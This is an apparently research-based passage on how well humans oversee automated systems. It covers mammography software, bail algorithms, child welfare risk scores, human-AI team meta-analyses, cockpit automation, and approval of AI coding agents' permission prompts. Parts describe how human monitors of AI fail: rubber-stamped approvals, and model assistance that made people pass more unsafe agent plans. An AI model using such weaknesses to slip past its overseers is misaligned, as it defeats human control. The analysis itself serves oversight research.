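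The British trial's average result hid the fact that the software helped some readers and hindered others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial's data, in which every reader had judged every case both with and without the software. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, the software raised the chance of recall for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the chance of recall for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points.

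Six readers are very few, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the groups after seeing the data. Some of the six may also have been lucky when reading without the software, although the researchers think this did not much affect the result. The pattern would make sense, since a weaker reader would miss many hard cancers anyway and has fewer correct recalls to lose. The best readers contribute most to error redundancy, so they are the readers an organization would least want to influence in this way.

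Experience may still protect readers against an explicit wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reported that this was the first study to directly examine how AI affects the accuracy of mammogram readers at every level of experience.

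When the machine's suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category for a mammogram about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 20%, 25% and 46% respectively, though the very experienced group had only five members. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how accurately the radiologists would have judged the same images alone. But the drops are so large that the wrong suggestions very probably caused much of them.

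### Whether people rely less on the machine when inputs change

Most experiments test people on the kind of case the machine was built for. This may understate how useful people are, since they might help more as inputs become less familiar. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this by making some of the test cases unlike the training cases. For instance, one can use data on older defendants to train a program that predicts reoffending, then test it on younger ones. They used two datasets on defendants and a third task, guessing people's professions from short biographies.

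On familiar kinds of cases, people helped by the program tended to do worse than the program alone in all three tasks. With unfamiliar defendants, they sometimes did slightly better than the program, and they were less likely to agree with its wrong predictions than with familiar defendants. This gives some support to the belief that people cope better with unusual cases. But the gap between assisted people and the program would also shrink if the program got worse, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that people became better at catching errors.

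With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the program more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied on a model more when the data differed from its training data. Telling people that the model might perform worse on some data reduced this over-reliance, but showing them charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to.

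These results conflict, and it is hard to say which is more typical. A person confused by an unfamiliar case has good reason to seek help, and the machine's answer may be the only help available. They would need to recognize that the case is unusual for the machine too.

Even professionals may not notice that a machine has started to fail more often. In the 2004 mammography study, the readers with the software had all used it in the earlier trial, but it missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new cases, up from roughly a third. Only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful. It had placed fewer distracting marks, which readers could see without knowing which women had cancer.

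Liu and colleagues also let some participants change details of a case and see how the program's prediction changed. These participants were more likely to find the program useful in the tasks about defendants, but they were no more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the program.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

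*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The study expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

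People with an AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So an organization that wanted only the best measured performance would, on average, have done better using just the people or just the AI, whichever performed better.

The average again combines opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds and an AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and another AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached 69%.

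Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this judgment mattered a lot. The explanation may also be partly statistical. If an experiment measures two scores imprecisely and uses the higher one as the standard, luck will sometimes raise that standard and make combinations look slightly worse than they are.

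The most recent update includes far more studies of generative AI, but its main finding is the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for papers, select them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and the AI did different parts of the task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the data may remain.

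Neither analysis measured how many of the AI's errors people caught. A person who copies a machine more accurate than they are can do much better than before without correcting any of its errors. Comparing people with and without AI assistance therefore provides poor evidence about oversight, even when the improvement is large.

### Help that made people repeat the model's errors

Shi and colleagues measured how many of the AI's errors people caught. They assembled 3,957 questions that an overseer of AI might have to decide, such as whether a model is lying, whether a factual answer is correct, or whether an agent's plan is safe. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected 35,613 judgments. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

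Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either gave it would therefore have been right on 78.0%. The correlations given earlier, 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, are based on these unaided answers.

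The researchers then tried two forms of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the person chose the final answer. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Unaided, compared with Sonnet | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Unaided, compared with Gemini | With Gemini's smaller tasks |
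|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People right where the model was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| People right where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Error correlation | about 0.4 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |
| Perfect selector | 78.0% | 72% | 76.6% | 71% |

The error correlations in the table follow from the published accuracy figures. With either form of help, people's errors coincided with the model's about as much as the two models' errors coincided with each other. This nearly eliminated the advantage of having a person as the second judge, but overall accuracy changed by two points at most, so it did not reveal the loss.

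Offering several answers was meant to help people recognize when the model's first choice was wrong, but it rarely did. On a set of questions about lying, when the first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. Picking at random from three answers would have been right a third of the time. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the question may have misled people and the model in the same way.

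With Gemini's help, people often had little left to decide. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller tasks, and in 86.5% of sessions nothing was left blank.

The results on agents' plans are the most worrying for a person who has to stop an unsafe action. Without help, people wrongly passed 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans. They wrongly passed 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's, although their accuracy on safe plans rose.

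There are several reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons as observational and do not claim that the help caused the changes, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the changes. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering two of the question sets for comparison, but not when helping people with them. The raters were crowd workers paid $15 for about an hour's work, and specialists might be harder to sway. The researchers also chose questions that models often got wrong, so the 12.7% correction opportunity is probably much larger than an overseer would find in ordinary work.

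Combining the person's and the model's answers afterwards gained little, as in the deferral tests in the previous section. The researchers tested 260 combinations of question set, form of help and measure of confidence. Even with the best rule for each, chosen after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the person or the model, whichever was more accurate.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

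Laboratory experiments usually include many machine errors, because researchers need enough of them to measure how often reviewers notice. Someone reviewing a good machine's work may see very few errors, and people miss a larger share of things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

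Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half had cancer.

One reason is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also demand stronger evidence, and this would happen even with a perfectly rational reviewer who wanted to make as few errors as possible. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of danger, measured as a score. Scores for harmless cases average 0 and scores for dangerous cases average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Let π be the share of dangerous cases and C the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm. The reviewer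 should object when the score exceeds

t = 1.5 + (1/3) × ln((1 − π) / (πC))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, C is 1. When half of the cases are dangerous, the best threshold is 1.5, and the reviewer misses about 7% of the dangerous cases. If one case in ten is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 2.2 and the reviewer misses 22% of them. At one in a hundred, it rises to about 3.0 and the reviewer misses 51%, although their eyesight and attention have not changed.

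A larger C lowers the threshold again. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer who sees one dangerous case in a hundred should return to a threshold of 1.5. Out of 10,000 cases, they would then catch 93 of the 100 dangerous ones but also raise about 660 false alarms, which few workplaces would welcome.

Improving the machine therefore tends to make the reviewer less effective. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 50% to 30% because errors are rarer. Uncaught errors still fall from 2.5% of cases to 0.35%, but the reviewer corrects only 0.15% of cases, compared with 2.5% before. A strong warning that software can fail may help a little. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that such a warning reduced over-reliance, including in an experiment where the targets were rarer.

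### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write software can also edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask the user for permission first. Harmful requests are presumably very rare, and each one comes in a long series of routine ones.

Anthropic has published figures for Claude Code, its programming agent. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent proceed without prompts in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

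People may well click "approve" without looking, but the 93% approval rate isn't proof of it. If the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly everything.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Let h be the share of prompts that are harmful, c the share of those that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user also refuses, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. The total share refused is

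hc + (1 − h)f

If 1% of prompts are harmful, which is probably far too high an estimate, a user who refuses every harmful prompt and 6.1% of the harmless ones approves 93% overall. A user who refuses no harmful prompts and 7.1% of the harmless ones also approves 93%. Users with catch rates of 100% and zero can therefore have the same approval rate.

A falling approval rate would not prove that users had become more careful. The agent might have become worse or started asking for approval of more doubtful actions. The approval rate also excludes actions that didn't trigger a prompt, including those the user had approved in advance.

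The rise in interruptions is more encouraging, but ambiguous. Experienced users may be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, which makes them humans on the loop. This could be a better use of their attention than reading hundreds of routine requests. But people also interrupt an agent to add a detail or because they changed their minds, and experienced users may interrupt more because they give it harder tasks. We cannot tell from the interruption rate how many harmful actions users stopped, or whether they stopped them in time.

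Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful. The test of agents' plans by Shi and colleagues meets that requirement, and unaided people did quite well on it. But those people knew judging the plans was their whole task. A programmer who approves 50 requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, would see a harmful one about once every 200 working days, usually while working on something else.

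## Human overrides in child welfare, courts and cancer screening

In real work, researchers can rarely establish which of a machine's outputs were wrong. They have come close in three settings, using a software fault in child welfare, the chance assignment of cases to judges in bail hearings, and a randomized trial in breast screening. In all three, trained professionals were deciding real cases.

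### When an override helps

Suppose a program estimates a 10% risk that a child is in danger, which means odds of 1 to 9. A teacher then phones the child welfare hotline and describes something that the program has no field for. If calls like this are nine times as common for children in danger as for other children, the odds rise to 9 to 9 and the risk to 50%. The worker who took the call has good reason to override the program. But if the worker reacts to something equally common in both groups, such as the caller's tone of voice, the risk is still 10% and the override only adds noise.

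A worker can also improve on the program using only the kinds of information it was designed to consider. If the program gave 10% because it read "no earlier reports" when the family's file contains four, the worker can catch the error by opening the file.

Noise does more harm when capacity is limited. An agency that can investigate only a fixed number of families has to drop one for each it adds. If workers, for no good reason, choose ten families with a 10% risk over ten with a 40% risk, the agency should expect to miss three more children in danger. A worker's information justifies a swap like this only if it outweighs the difference between the two risks.

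### A data fault in Allegheny County

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score. One statistical model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another the chance that somebody will report the child again. Each model converts its estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and workers see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the county can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

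The county later discovered that some scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values, so the models had worked with false family histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with those the same models gave when rerun later. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation. For most of the remaining 11,802 reports, the two scores were equal or very close. Some mismatches were not strictly errors, because details such as the suspected perpetrator's identity had changed since the call.

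Child welfare workers did not always follow the displayed score. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label but showed a removal score more than 12 points too low, workers sent it for investigation about as often as cases that carried the label.

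Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all cases with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they showed no clear sign of recognizing inflated ones. This may be because ignoring a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval. Workers may also fear leaving a child in danger more than ordering an unnecessary visit.

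De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, in the 11–15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had good reason to send someone to investigate.

The study is fairly good evidence of error redundancy. The workers and the tool relied on many of the same records, but the fault was not a common-cause failure because it lay in the queries the tool used to read them. The workers could open the files themselves and had also heard the caller. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing workers the model's inputs might have helped them find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

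### How much of this was correction

Workers who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the records that raise the corrected score also worry people. But the workers did use the tool. After it was introduced, the share of cases deserving a mandatory label that they sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. They seem to have relied on the score only in part, which limits both the damage from wrong scores and the benefit from correct ones.

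The study tests only one kind of machine error, faulty input data. The corrected score is what the tool would have shown with the right data, and it can still be wrong about a family. The workers made up for faulty inputs, but the study doesn't show whether they would also notice a flaw in the model itself.

The fault also did not affect families at random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the data in a follow-up, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using a regression that adjusts for the corrected score, the type of allegation and the worker. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher where the displayed score had been too low than where it had been correct. If workers had only been undoing the fault, they would have treated the two groups alike. The families whose displayed scores were too low were probably at greater risk than even their corrected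 scores indicated, perhaps because a false zero matters most for a family with a long record. Some apparent corrections may therefore have been responses to danger that neither score captured.

The regression also showed slight automation bias around the mandatory label. If the label was missing by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower, other things being equal. A label shown by mistake roughly doubled the odds, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

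Because the study is retrospective, the researchers could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. They suspect that workers' access to the raw records and their experience of making these decisions without a score both helped. That experience will fade as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. Closer agreement with the scores isn't a mistake in itself, but it may leave the county less protected if the scores go wrong again.

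### The same tool and racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points if the Allegheny tool had decided by itself, sending every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

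The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022).

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
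| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held up, but a smaller gap doesn't prove better judgment. If the workers had followed the tool for 40% of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would also have been about 7 points.

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors, and the interviews suggest that the workers did not override the tool at random. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. In this worker's view, a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." The tool used criminal history as an input. If Black families in the county have more old records of this kind, workers who discount those records will narrow the racial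 gap.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the workers' overrides were right. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers with the tool for 46.5%. With the better data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. A decision to investigate counted as right if the county removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate counted as right if neither happened. A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so neither the tool nor the workers did noticeably better than chance. The problem probably lies more with the measure than with the tool or the workers. For example, an investigation that prevents a removal by getting a family the help it needs can count as a mistake. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data show whether the tool or the workers are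 more accurate.

Other studies measure how the tool changed the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse (2026) found that its introduction reduced disparities between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a tool that would produce larger disparities than the workers if it decided alone could still help them reduce theirs. But the benefit may be small. Fogliato and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool had no significant effect on disparities, and in the table above the workers' gap shrank by less than a point.

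### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommends detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges can ignore its recommendation for any reason. Of the defendants it recommended detaining, 54% went free before trial, while 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail, some because they hadn't paid bail.

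A judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct simply by being strict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate)

Both rates count only released defendants. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but uses a different threshold for release, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means the judge's ranking is worse than the algorithm's.

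The difficulty is that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. The researchers get around this as follows:

1. They find the score cutoff at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge.
2. They look at how all 62 judges treated defendants at or below that cutoff. Which judge hears a case is largely a matter of chance, so the judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them.
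3. They plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, and extend the trend line to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff.
4. The misconduct rate at that point is their estimate for the algorithm.

For instance, they estimate that the algorithm would have a misconduct rate of 13.8% if it released just over 80% of defendants.

On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by picking the same number of defendants at random. The 90% figure is also in the abstract of Angelova and colleagues' journal version.

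A judge who does worse than chance is detaining people who are less risky than those released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. By the same estimate, detention still prevented some misconduct, because releasing everyone would have raised the number of defendants committing it from about 13 to 15 per 100, even though the rate among those released would have fallen.

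The result depends on extending the trend lines correctly. In a more cautious version, which extends them only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm. Judges might also care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

The share of judges who beat the algorithm is much less certain. The 10% estimate represents about six of the 62 judges, and its standard error is about six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. But differences in skill between judges seem to persist. A judge whose predicted Δ, based on earlier cases, was one point higher had a Δ about 0.7 points higher, on average, in later cases.

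### What the better judges seem to use

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify individual judges who beat the algorithm. They therefore classed judges as low-skill if they were at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

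The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges and had about as many years of experience. The only characteristic that clearly distinguished them was that fewer were former police officers.

Both groups also used the information available to the algorithm, such as criminal history, in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, and the low-skill judges' were worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they use information that the algorithm lacks.

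The low-skill judges were less willing to release defendants with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, though these facts are weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing than the high-skill judges to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a very serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rates barely changed.

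In a survey, the high-skill judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. High-skill judges were also more likely to order supervision or impose drug and alcohol conditions, and less likely to set money bail. Supervision or treatment might prevent misconduct, in which case some of the high-skill judges' advantage comes from the conditions they set rather than from their choice of whom to release.

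Judges in this court have little chance to learn anything useful about a defendant. They generally decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, and the judges typically ask the defendant no questions.

Judges may also follow or override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the election, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change how much a judge stands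 to lose from a decision. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can presumably share the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Even so, the German programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

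The remaining cancers include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. More human readers would not have caught all of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

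The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's job. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, as described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

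| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is less than the 66% that CoDoC's developers calculated from historical data, but it was measured in a working screening programme. If we count only the first and second readings, a 44% reduction means that 100 mammograms needed 112 readings instead of 200, so about 12% had two readers.

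The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents these cancers. The trial still met its goal, because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than screening without it, but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel is more optimistic, because most of the extra cancers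 were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI supports replacing the second radiologist with software for most mammograms, provided that the software selects which ones. It doesn't show that software can also replace the first, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. The trial also can't separate the benefit of assigning second readers to the mammograms the software rated riskiest from the benefit of the software's marks on the images. Its totals include any harm from misleading marks, which caused errors in the laboratory studies described earlier.

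The main danger in this arrangement is that the software will score a cancer below 10, leaving only one radiologist to look for it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version used in MASAI to past mammograms. That version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have had only one reader. It also gave the highest score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. The software might therefore help radiologists catch some of the cancers they now miss, but only if they can find something to act on after seeing a high score.

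A newer version of the software recognized 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists already find, more than the earlier version did, but the share it flagged of those they miss was almost unchanged, at 44.5%. This makes it safer for deciding which mammograms need only one reader, but no better as a backup for the radiologists.

A large German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), tested AI as an addition to the two human readers. According to figures in the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, screening with AI found about 18% more cancers, and a recall was 20% more likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. The study was not randomized, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement. It is good evidence that AI can help in everyday practice, but it provides little evidence on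 whether a reader could be removed, because the programme kept both.

Another design makes the software an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarizes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than double reading alone. The AI can't influence the first two readers, so they still back each other up, but this design doesn't reduce radiologists' workload as MASAI did.

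### Information, feedback and discretion

| | Information the machine lacks | Feedback on decisions | Freedom to depart from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline workers | The phone call and the original records | Results of investigations, and new reports about some of the other families | Wide, but a supervisor must approve ignoring a mandatory label |
| Bail judges | Details in a written report | Misconduct by released defendants only | Almost complete |
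| Mammogram readers | Little, since both read the same image | Further tests on recalled women, and interval cancers among the rest | Radiologists decide whom to recall, but in MASAI the software decided how many of them looked |

Overrides looked most useful in Allegheny County, where workers had separate information directly relevant to the decision. The judges also had information the algorithm lacked, but most of them would have done better to ignore it. Radiologists have little extra information, so combining human and machine readings helps mainly because they detect different things in the same image.

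A lack of feedback may explain part of the judges' poor record. A judge who detains a harmless defendant never finds out, because someone in jail cannot show that they would have behaved well outside it. When police rearrest someone who was released, a different judge generally hears the case, so the judge who released them may never learn of the mistake. Screening programmes can at least count interval cancers and trace them back to the original mammograms. Child welfare agencies fall in between, because they hear again about a family they wrongly left alone only if somebody calls.

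People with more discretion did not make better decisions. The judges had the most and mostly used it badly, but hotline workers with none would have had to act on the faulty scores. How much discretion is useful seems to depend on what people know and whether anyone checks how they use it.

These comparisons have different baselines, so we can't use them to rank the three professions. The Allegheny study compared workers' decisions with a corrected score, and the bail study compared judges with an algorithm acting alone. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so we don't know how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected.

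## Pilots as the backup to cockpit automation

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot has to work out what has gone wrong while flying the aircraft, and a wrong movement can do harm within seconds. A radiologist, by contrast, can take another minute over a difficult mammogram without harming the patient.

The autopilot flies an airliner for most of a long flight while the pilots watch, which makes them humans on the loop. A takeover usually has six steps:

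1. The automation meets a condition outside its design, such as ice in the tubes that measure airspeed, or a sensor that sends wrong values marked as valid.
2. The automation either disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly, or keeps flying and acts on the bad data.
3. The crew notice a problem from an alarm, a display or the aircraft's movement.
4. One pilot keeps the aircraft on a safe path, usually before anybody knows the cause.
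5. The crew work out what has failed and find the right procedure.
6. They carry it out, and the aircraft responds.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because a crew that loses control at the start may never be able to diagnose the fault. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, points out that an airliner's safety depends on the crew first controlling the flight path and then quickly diagnosing the fault.

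### Why automation weakens its own backup

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process makes the operator's remaining work harder. She was a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which is when the process is hardest to control.

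The most obvious problem is lack of practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If the process then behaves oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the fault or a clumsy correction.

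Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time. Someone who has been watching a system instead of controlling it also tends to notice trouble later and take longer to understand it, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem.

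People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to do most of the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. When the controller can no longer compensate, the operator has to take over a process that is already out of control. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously.

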